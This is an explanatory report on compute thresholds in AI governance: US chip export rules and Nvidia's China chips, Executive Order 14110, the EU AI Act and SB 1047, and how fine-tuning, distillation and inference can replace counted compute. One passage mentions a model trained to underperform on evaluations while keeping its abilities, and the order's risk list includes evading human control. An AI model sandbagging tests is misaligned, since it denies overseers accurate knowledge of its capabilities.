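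To stay under the licensing thresholds, Nvidia had to make chips much less powerful than the H100. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity it performs half that, about 989 trillion, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4. Both are more than three times their licensing thresholds.

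The H20 uses the same die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. According to specifications that became public in November 2023, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. At that density, the nearest threshold is the start of the notification band, at a TPP of 2,400. The H20 is 1.3 per cent below it.

The same calculation for other Nvidia chips, with rounded specifications, gives these results:

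| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Free |
| A100, A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H100, H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Free |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Free |
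| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.3 | Free |

Each of the three new chips falls just below a different threshold. The L20 is 2 per cent below the density threshold of 3.2, and the L2 is 3.5 per cent below the TPP threshold of 1,600. Three chips are too few for a statistical test, but Nvidia almost certainly designed them to fit the limits, since all three come so close and were announced for China weeks after the rule. The thresholds again seem to be based on the A100, whose density of 6.0 is just above the density threshold of 5.92.

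The density measure also ranked some chips oddly. The L4, a small card for running models, needs a full licence even though it has less processing power than the H20, because its die is about a third of the size. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the rule covered the L4, since they thought even advocates of strict controls did not want to restrict it. Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by cutting TPP by a fifth, from the L4's level to the L2's.

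With the H20, Nvidia exploited a weakness in how the rule measures area. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count, so a maker cannot lower a chip's density by attaching cheap silicon from an old factory. But an official confirmed in November 2023 that exporters should count the whole area of those dies, including circuits the maker has switched off. Nvidia could therefore lower the H20's density by disabling parts of a large die. This is expensive, because each H20 uses as much advanced silicon as an H100.

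### What the H20 could still do

Unlike the A800, the H20 was much worse for training than the chip it replaced. It has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, and its TPP is only 18 per cent higher than that of the V100, which came out six years earlier. But Nvidia gave it more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and faster memory access (4 terabytes per second instead of 3.35). Because the rules no longer included a bandwidth test, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the H800.

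Fast memory matters most when a model is producing text. The model generates an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. The H100 can read all of this at most 48 times a second, and the H20 at most 57 times, which is 19 per cent more. The H20 is slower at arithmetic, but that hardly matters here because it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than half a millisecond to do the calculations for one token.

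This simple estimate comes close to the figure from Patel and colleagues, who put the H20 at over 20 per cent faster than the H100 for language model inference. The advantage depends on how many people the chip serves at once. A chip can read the parameters once and then calculate a token for each user, so each extra user adds arithmetic without requiring another read of the parameters. With the same idealised figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. Long conversations shift the advantage back towards the H20, because the chip must also read a processed form of each user's earlier text from memory.

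Neither version of the rule measured memory bandwidth. The 2022 bandwidth test explicitly excluded connections to memory, and the 2023 rule had no bandwidth test. This was reasonable at the time for officials mainly worried about training. IFP argues that it stopped being reasonable once developers began using inference to create training data, run reinforcement learning and improve a finished model's answers. In 2025, IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the controls.

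Another limit did apply to the H20. Since October 2022, American rules had prohibited sending even otherwise uncontrolled chips to China for use in a supercomputer, defined as a machine that could perform more than 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculates that a data centre would exceed this limit with about 2,700 H20s. The rule addressed linked chips directly, but whether it applies depends on what the seller knows or has reason to believe about the buyer's plans. IFP thinks that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, very likely exceeded the limit, because training one of its models on a smaller cluster would have taken at least four months. This is an inference, since Tencent has not said how long the training took.

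### Gaming cards

The 2023 rule was looser for chips that their makers had not "designed or marketed" for data centres. Such a chip was unrestricted up to a TPP of 4,800, whatever its density, and above that it required only notification. The bureau wanted to keep the new thresholds from covering more gaming cards as those cards became faster. According to CSET, officials decide whether a chip counts as a data-centre chip by looking for features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and by reading the maker's press releases and data sheets.

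Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card and its L40S data-centre card use the same type of die, but the L40S needed a full licence for China, while the 4090, with a TPP of about 5,290, needed only notification. The requirements also depended on the buyer's location. By CSET's reading, Nvidia had to notify the government before sending a 4090 to China, but not before sending one to the Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu, a Chinese company.

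In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China. It had 11 per cent fewer processing cores than the standard 4090 and a TPP of about 4,710, just under the threshold, so it needed no notification either. Its TPP was twice the H20's, and its density would have required a full licence for a data-centre chip. Nvidia did the same in January 2025 with the RTX 5090D, which had about 30 per cent less AI processing speed than the standard 5090 and a TPP of about 4,750. That August, after the government had begun to restrict memory bandwidth, Nvidia released a second version with a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth.

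A gaming card is a poor substitute for an H100 in a large training run because it has less memory and no fast links to other cards. It is more useful for running smaller models or training them on a few cards. The card's legal category depends on how its maker designs and markets it, but the buyer decides where to install it. The threshold of 4,800 limits how powerful an exempt card can become, as long as the government does not change it.

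### Compliance and purpose

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, publicly criticised Nvidia for designing chips around the rule. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" to offer compliant products (Tom's Hardware, *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*, 2023).

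Nvidia had the better legal argument, because a published threshold lets an exporter work out for itself whether a sale is lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security had rewritten its formula partly because companies complained that the old one was ambiguous. When a commenter suggested that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the bureau replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", so it did not expect companies to enforce a purpose that the rules did not state.

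Raimondo was right about the effect of the first redesign. The government had tried to limit China's ability to train advanced models, and the A800 and H800 preserved most of that ability. The case against the H20 was weaker in 2023, because the new rule did greatly reduce the training performance of the best chip Nvidia could freely sell in China. The H20 was strong at inference, which the rule did not try to limit.

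Raimondo's threat to control such chips the next day could have discouraged companies from designing them if they had believed it, because a chip maker has to recover the cost of a redesign before the rule changes again. But a cut-down version of an existing chip is cheap to develop, and the government moved slowly. IFP says the H800 was on sale for almost seven months before the government blocked it. The H20 needed no special licence until April 2025, sixteen months after Raimondo's speech.

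Faster or stricter controls would have risked sending more Chinese buyers to the Chinese company Huawei. Some were already turning to it, and its Ascend 910B chip performed somewhere between the A100 and the H100, according to Patel and colleagues. The bureau acknowledged that its rules might help Chinese suppliers fill the gap left by American ones. An American licence requirement cannot stop one Chinese company from selling to another, although the US government did restrict Huawei's access to the foreign factories and equipment it needed. IFP judged in 2025 that Huawei could not yet make enough chips to replace the H20, which suggests that, for the time being, most buyers who lost access to Nvidia's chips would have had to make do with less computing power.

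## The first training-compute thresholds and the dispute over them, 2023–2024

In October 2023, the same month the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its chip rules, President Joe Biden signed an order that set thresholds for AI models. The European Union and California wrote their own within a year, although California's never became law. Developers could lawfully cross any of these thresholds by accepting extra duties, so they had less reason than Nvidia to design around them, but critics expected them to do so anyway.

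### Executive Order 14110

The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models", defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these tasks. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, explains that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can often remove such safeguards.

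A developer cannot tell from this definition whether a model it has not yet trained will qualify. The order therefore required the commerce secretary to set measurable conditions and update them regularly. The thresholds in the first section (10²⁶ operations for most models, 10²³ for biological ones and 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters) applied only until the secretary did so. Companies had to report planned training runs as well as current ones, and identify who held the finished model's parameters.

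The cluster threshold was high compared with the model threshold. At full speed, a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. A cluster a tenth as fast, which its owner did not have to report, could do the same in four months. In practice both would take longer, because chips rarely reach their peak speed in training. The cluster reports could not reveal every site where somebody might cross the model threshold, so the government still depended on developers to report their training runs.

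The biological threshold was easier to avoid. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who headed a research lab at Cohere, points out that a developer could keep biological data below half of the total and so face the 10²⁶ threshold instead of the 10²³ one. For example, a developer planning a run of 10²⁴ operations on data that is 60 per cent biological could bring that share below half by adding ordinary text equal to slightly more than a fifth of the original data. The developer would then use more compute and train on all the same biological data, yet no longer have to report the model. Hooker names Galactica-120B as a model with biological abilities that would probably escape the lower threshold. Galactica shows that the gap existed, but because it dates from 2022, before the order, it is not evidence that the order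 led anyone to use the gap.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, 15 months after it was issued, according to Longterm Wiki's *US Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The 10²⁶ figure remained in use for a time. The American AI Diffusion Framework also used it, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast of how many models will cross such thresholds.

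### Article 51 of the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider then takes on the duties described in the first section, unless it can show that the presumption is wrong.

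The AI Act counts "cumulative" training compute, and an explanatory recital includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that another model produces). A developer therefore gains nothing under the Act by moving operations from pre-training to fine-tuning. It could in theory gain by switching to integer arithmetic, which the American order counted but the Act does not. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to refer just to "operations", though AI training mostly used floating-point numbers at the time.

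The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the quality of its data and the number of its users. This makes staying below the threshold less attractive. The hypothetical developer in the first section could comply for $40 million or stay below the threshold and lose $25 million. If the Commission designates the smaller model with probability *q*, staying below costs an average of 25 + 40*q* million dollars. If *q* exceeds 37.5 per cent, building the larger model and complying costs less.

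The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still sets it at 10²⁵. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

### California's SB 1047

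California's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), went furthest. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, shows that before training a covered model, developers would have needed protections against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, they would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable and required a yearly outside audit from 2026.

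The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The second condition would have raised the threshold automatically as computing became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10²⁶ before the bill applied. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so after one doubling the developer could have used about 2.9 × 10²⁶. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not lowered the $100 million, so it could not have covered a $50 million model that better algorithms had made dangerous.

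The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Smaller changes would generally have produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer still had to take reasonable care. Few companies would have reached the fine-tuning threshold in 2024. Heim and Koessler's highest figure for fine-tuning a large model is 14 per cent of its pre-training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is 1.4 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold.

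The definitions left gaps. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, although the original developer's tests had to allow for such changes. The fine-tuning threshold also applied only to models that were already covered. If one company trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵, the total would exceed 10²⁶, but the drafters did not specify whether to add the two companies' operations together.

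Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Transformer quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

### A filter for deciding which models to examine

Newsom's question assumes that a regulator can evaluate a model's risks before deciding whether the law applies to it. Heim and Koessler argue that it usually can't. A model's abilities can't be tested until it is at least partly trained, and the results can change with small differences in how the tester words a question. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests while keeping its abilities. The number of users is unknown until after release. But a developer can estimate compute before training and, as noted earlier, cannot easily cut it without weakening the model.

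Supporters see the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a way to select models for closer examination, not as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The results of that examination should then determine most of the precautions. The EU similarly requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users there, whatever those users do. Transformer adds that without such a filter every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford more easily than startups.

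This is a good defence against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since an examination can clear them. It works less well against substitution, because nobody is obliged to examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the later stages cannot correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler suggest regulators could leave a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements in post-training. A lower threshold would give developers less room to build a dangerous model beneath it, but would require more companies to test models that turn out to be safe.

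### The objections

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. She adds that neither the American nor the European authorities had justified their choice of threshold.

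Her examples compare parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. They also compare older models with newer ones, whereas Transformer maintains that the most advanced language models at any given time have been those trained with the most compute. Both observations can be true, because compute may rank this year's models fairly well and still be a poor guide to how they compare with those of three years ago. In that case, over time a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as the ones it was written to cover, even if no developer tries to avoid it.

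Regulators could respond by moving the threshold, but the right direction is not obvious. Better algorithms let developers build powerful models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. They also let more companies build such models, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare small firms. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a relative one, covering the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models on an index of several measures. Because the cutoff would depend on what everyone else built, developers would find it hard to aim just below it, but even those not trying to avoid it would not know before training whether they had to comply.

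The policy writer Dean Ball made the argument closest to substitution in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in spring 2024. Compute is a cost that AI companies already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. American banking law also regulates banks more strictly as they grow, but banks generally want to grow. Ball predicted that governments would either keep raising the threshold, and so regulate only the largest companies, or leave it alone and eventually cover much of the industry.

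In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter focuses on familiar harms such as bias, invasions of privacy, opaqueness and environmental harm. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, she wants the EU to prohibit more practices and add more "high-risk" categories. A model can discriminate against job applicants however little compute its developer used, so a threshold is a poor tool for that problem. Heim and Koessler agree, and would regulate such harms according to how people use a system. Her criticism is therefore a reason not to rely on thresholds alone, but a much weaker objection to using them to find models that might help someone build a weapon.

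### The price of replacing compute

The claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade holds for a fixed training method, but a developer can change its method. It can buy better data, or have the model generate several answers and choose the best. How hard a threshold is to evade depends on the exchange rate *r*, the amount a developer must spend on improvements that don't count toward the threshold to replace one dollar of compute that does.

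At $70 million per 10²⁶ operations, a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ costs $210 million. Cutting it to 10²⁶ saves $140 million, but replacing the lost capability costs $140 million times *r*, so the developer's net loss is $140 million × (*r* − 1). If *r* is below 1, the uncounted improvements are cheaper, and a sensible developer would choose them even without the law. If complying costs $40 million, as in the earlier example, the developer prefers to comply once *r* exceeds about 1.3. The law therefore causes substitution only when *r* is between 1 and about 1.3.

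The range depends on the size of the planned run:

| Planned run (operations) | Cost of the compute above 10²⁶ | The law causes substitution if *r* is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $14m | 1 and 3.9 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $70m | 1 and 1.6 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | $140m | 1 and 1.3 |
| 10 × 10²⁶ | $630m | 1 and 1.06 |

A developer slightly above the threshold will accept a poor substitute for compute, while one far above it needs a substitute that is almost as good. In reality, *r* also changes as the developer moves spending away from compute. A developer that divides its budget well has already made every improvement that is cheaper than compute, so the next one costs about the same as the compute it replaces, and later ones cost more. The evasion argument therefore depends on how quickly *r* rises.

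Both sides cited a 2023 estimate that various improvements made after pre-training gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Hooker took this to mean that thresholds ignored much of what makes a model capable. Heim and Koessler replied that such improvements help all models and seldom let a small one overtake a model trained with far more compute. But the estimate does not settle how fast *r* rises, because it covers the total gain from techniques developers were already adopting, not what a developer trying to stay below a threshold would gain by spending more on them. Later work on fine-tuning, distillation and inference gives better evidence on that additional gain.

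Heim and Koessler weakened their case by recommending that regulators count only pre-training. They reasoned that fine-tuning used little compute and that measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. But developers had chosen to use little compute for fine-tuning when they had no legal reason to use more, and a threshold that excludes post-training gives them one. The EU's cumulative count removes this incentive but requires more record-keeping. The main things it leaves uncounted are inference after release and better methods.

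### Whether developers responded

Ball's argument needs evidence that developers reduced compute because of a threshold. His own premise makes this hard to find, because if companies cut compute to save money, a model that falls below a threshold is weak evidence that the threshold influenced them. Hooker notes that many biological models were within a factor of ten of the 10²³ threshold, but her examples date from as early as 2020, before the order, so their closeness to the threshold does not show that developers were responding to it. At least one model she discusses, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the threshold by a factor of six.

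The American measures were unlikely to produce better evidence of a shift in investment. SB 1047 never took effect. The executive order's main threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was above the training compute of every existing model when Biden signed it, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported crossing it, according to Heim and Koessler. Most developers would have stayed below it in those months even without the order. Unlike Nvidia with the A800, none of them announced a product whose specifications made sense only as a way to satisfy a rule.

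The European threshold is more informative because developers had already reached it. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra among the models that had probably passed 10²⁵ operations by July 2024. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it in the following months, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. Developers as a group have evidently not treated 10²⁵ as a ceiling. Some may still have used less compute in a training run to stay below it, and most of the crossings so far came before August 2026, when the EU's rules for these models became enforceable and breaking them became more expensive.

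## Fine-tuning, distillation and inference as substitutes for training compute, 2024–2025

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, gathered estimates of how much training compute four techniques can replace: fine-tuning, learning from an existing model, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. They support thresholds and wanted governments to close the gaps. They warn that they had to piece the figures together from experiments done mostly for purposes other than measuring compute savings.

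The table shows how large a conventional training run each technique could match with 10²⁶ counted operations, if the estimates held for models of that size.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Equivalent conventional training run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, if uncounted | Measurable gain from about 15% extra compute | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times less compute | Up to 10²⁷ |
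| Enlarging an existing model | 20–76% less compute | 1.25–4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference | About 100 times less training compute | 10²⁸ |

### Fine-tuning and reasoning

Fine-tuning performs the same kind of operations as pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from continued training under another name, so they asked how much extra compute it takes to improve a model measurably. They used data from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how a language model's loss depends on its size, its data and its compute. Loss in that study varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so a fall of 2 per cent would be statistically significant. In the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The required increase in compute is therefore

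0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent, which they round to 15.

They recommended that American regulators count fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute, in one run or several. Most fine-tuning falls far below that level, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to follow. The exemption would leave a small gap, because a developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tune it with 14 per cent more, for a total of 1.03 × 10²⁶, without the fine-tuning counting towards a threshold of 10²⁶.

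A larger problem is that the calculation concerns extra pre-training, so it is of little use for judging what fine-tuning can do. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Reasoning models provide stronger evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute, discussed them in a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was probably built from its earlier model GPT-4o. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77 per cent and GPT-4o scored 48. On hard competition mathematics, o1 scored 95 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although OpenAI has not published the figure.

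A 15 per cent exemption would have excluded all of that reasoning training. Counting it would hardly have helped, since it would have raised the total by less than a tenth. A threshold on total training operations gives operations at every stage the same weight, but those in reasoning training apparently raised these scores far more than the same number of extra pre-training operations would have.

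Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain from reasoning models as a multiple of pre-training compute. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for one family of models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On the science test, this was about 9 times the compute GPT-4o had actually used. Estimated multiples for several OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

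Only part of this gain comes from training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, and a comparison of the two suggested that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. The two effects multiply, so each is worth roughly a factor of three. The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model started from. The gain also varies by task, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks and little or none in guessing where a photograph was taken or in writing fiction. Reasoning helps most when answers are easy to check, as they are on most benchmarks, so the average gain in ordinary use may be smaller.

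### Learning from another model

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Ordinary training text gives only the word that came next. A teacher can supply a score for every possible next word, so the student also learns that "Sydney" is a more reasonable mistake than "banana" when the answer is "Canberra". The student learns more from each example and so needs less compute.

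Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two similar techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained systems demonstrate a task to a new one, which may surpass them. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier system to speed up the training of its successor. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that all three can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

The tenfold figure combines comparisons of training compute, model size and training steps, which are different quantities. Orca, a language model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, an early language model, but a model smaller than its teacher may also perform worse. A kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15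 when the aim was to match an earlier system, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it.

For a threshold, the relevant comparison is between a distilled model and an equally good model trained without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one such comparison, in which the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute. At that rate, a distilled model trained with 10²⁶ operations would match a conventional model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶, well below the 10²⁷ in the table above.

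Distillation also saves less compute than it appears to, because somebody had to train the teacher model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. Training both models therefore took 103 per cent of BERT's training compute, plus whatever BERT used to produce the scores DistilBERT learned from. A developer saves training compute overall only if the teacher already exists or can teach several students. Developers often have such a teacher. Meta, for example, trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 with the help of a larger model called Behemoth.

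Since neither the American order nor the AI Act addressed model reuse, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two remedies. One was to cover every student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold. This would cover a developer that kept a large teacher private and sold only the student, if regulators could find out about the teacher, but it would also cover tiny students with few of their teachers' abilities. The other was to lower the threshold tenfold for models that learn from other models, to 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. This would treat the largest saving in compute as typical, and if most developers distil their models, it would lower the threshold for nearly everyone.

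Distillation needs a teacher model, so an absolute cap on training compute would limit it. Developers could distil existing strong models, but nobody could lawfully train a larger teacher. Some students would still outperform their teachers, as kickstarted systems can, so the cap would slow improvement through distillation without stopping it.

### Synthetic data and reward models

Developers can also train one model on text generated by another. This requires only the teacher model's finished text, not its scores, so the two models can belong to different companies. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this synthetic data took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, and regards phi-4 as an extreme case.

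A model can fall above or below a threshold depending on whether the law counts the compute used to generate training data. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in total, a quarter of them to generate data. The EU counts all of them, which puts the model over its threshold. A law that excluded data generation, as the American order did, would count only 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

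Newer methods make it harder to say where data generation ends. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. AI developers also use models to check the quality of existing text and discard the worst of it, or to add missing steps to mathematical solutions. This work takes compute and can improve the final model, but it is unclear whether it belongs in a count of training operations.

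Epoch AI notes that the regulations also ignored the compute used for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train a reward model, and its quality strongly affects what the main model learns. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's researchers gave some of the credit to a "universal verifier", a system for judging answers. Epoch AI does not estimate how much ordinary training a better reward model can replace, and it considers the contribution of such methods, especially their interactions, poorly understood. A regulator who added their operations to a model's total might therefore learn little more about what the model can do.

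### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can also add new parameters to a trained model and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos compare this to adding blank grey matter to a brain. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained.

The range of 20 to 76 per cent for compute savings comes from half a dozen papers. Unlike the sources on distillation, these mostly report compute savings directly, but for models that are very small by current standards. One method saved 45 per cent on BERT and 22 per cent on a version of GPT-2. Another method produced the highest figure, 76 per cent, on DeiT-B, which classifies images. It saved 60 per cent on a small GPT model and 39 per cent on BERT, so 60 per cent is a fairer upper limit for language models.

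If enlarging an existing model saves 60 per cent of the training compute, a run of 10²⁶ operations could match a conventional run of 2.5 × 10²⁶. If the law did not count the compute used to train the original model, a developer could gain more by training that model just below the threshold and then enlarging it with a second run just below the threshold. The EU's cumulative count would probably add the two runs together, but it was unclear whether the American order would. To account for the compute saved by enlarging, Pistillo and Villalobos suggested lowering the US threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10²⁵ operations or, more cautiously, 2 × 10²⁵.

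### Exchanging training for inference

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that none of the American or European thresholds counted the compute a model uses after release. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use this compute: generating many answers in parallel, improving one answer step by step, and letting the model decide how long to reason.

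Generating many answers is the easiest of these to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of finding the answer in 100 attempts and is almost certain to find it in 1,000. But the extra attempts are useful only if someone or something can pick out the right answer. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, but choosing among a thousand business plans would take a competent judge. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, using a mathematical model, that extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training only if the reward model that chooses among the answers is good and the task is easy enough.

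Most of the published exchange rates go back to Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They analysed existing results on language models, code and image models, and ran their own experiments with programs that play the board game Hex. Their estimates depend on the task:

| Task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
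| Most language tasks | 10–100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that divide into steps | 100–1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Coding and formal proofs, with automatic checks | 100,000–1,000,000 times | 1,000–10,000 times |

Pistillo and Villalobos describe the middle row as the usual case, but the original study gives that rate only for problems that involve step-by-step reasoning or that a model can break into easier parts. For most language tasks the saving is about tenfold, so the last row of the table at the start of this section overstates what extra inference can usually do.

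The amount of training compute that inference can replace is also limited. In the Hex experiments, searching through more possible moves could replace training for weaker players, but not for players close to perfect play. Combining several techniques usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because they often improve a model in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to reduce training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most.

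### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. They put the normal inference compute for such a model at about 10¹¹ operations, but the developer uses 10¹⁵. They treat the excess as three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and convert it into two orders of training compute:

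10²⁴ × 10² = 10²⁶

The model would then exceed the EU's threshold tenfold, although its training had not changed.

The step from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ is actually four orders of magnitude. This doesn't change the result for most tasks, because gains are expected to level off after two or three orders.

The baseline Pistillo and Villalobos use is a more serious problem. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating a token takes about two. With the 20 or so training tokens per parameter that Chinchilla recommends, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has about 90 billion parameters and needs 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token. Pistillo and Villalobos say they are measuring inference per request, but their baseline of 10¹¹ operations is roughly what such a model needs for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would exceed it by three orders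 of magnitude, so on a literal reading almost any chatbot of this size would count as a 10²⁶ model. A workable rule would have to start from the length of a typical answer, which varies between tasks and has grown with reasoning models.

### Inference after release and inference during training

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two uses of extra inference that affect thresholds differently: inference at deployment, when a finished model answers users' questions, and inference during training, when a developer runs a model to help produce a better one.

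For inference at deployment he offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is given 10,000 times as much inference compute. If each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of training compute, this adds 2.8 orders, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. Ord concluded that this threatened the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He took the exchange rate partly from Villalobos and Atkinson, so his example does not independently support their estimate. He also acknowledged that many methods stop improving long before they can use 10,000 times the compute.

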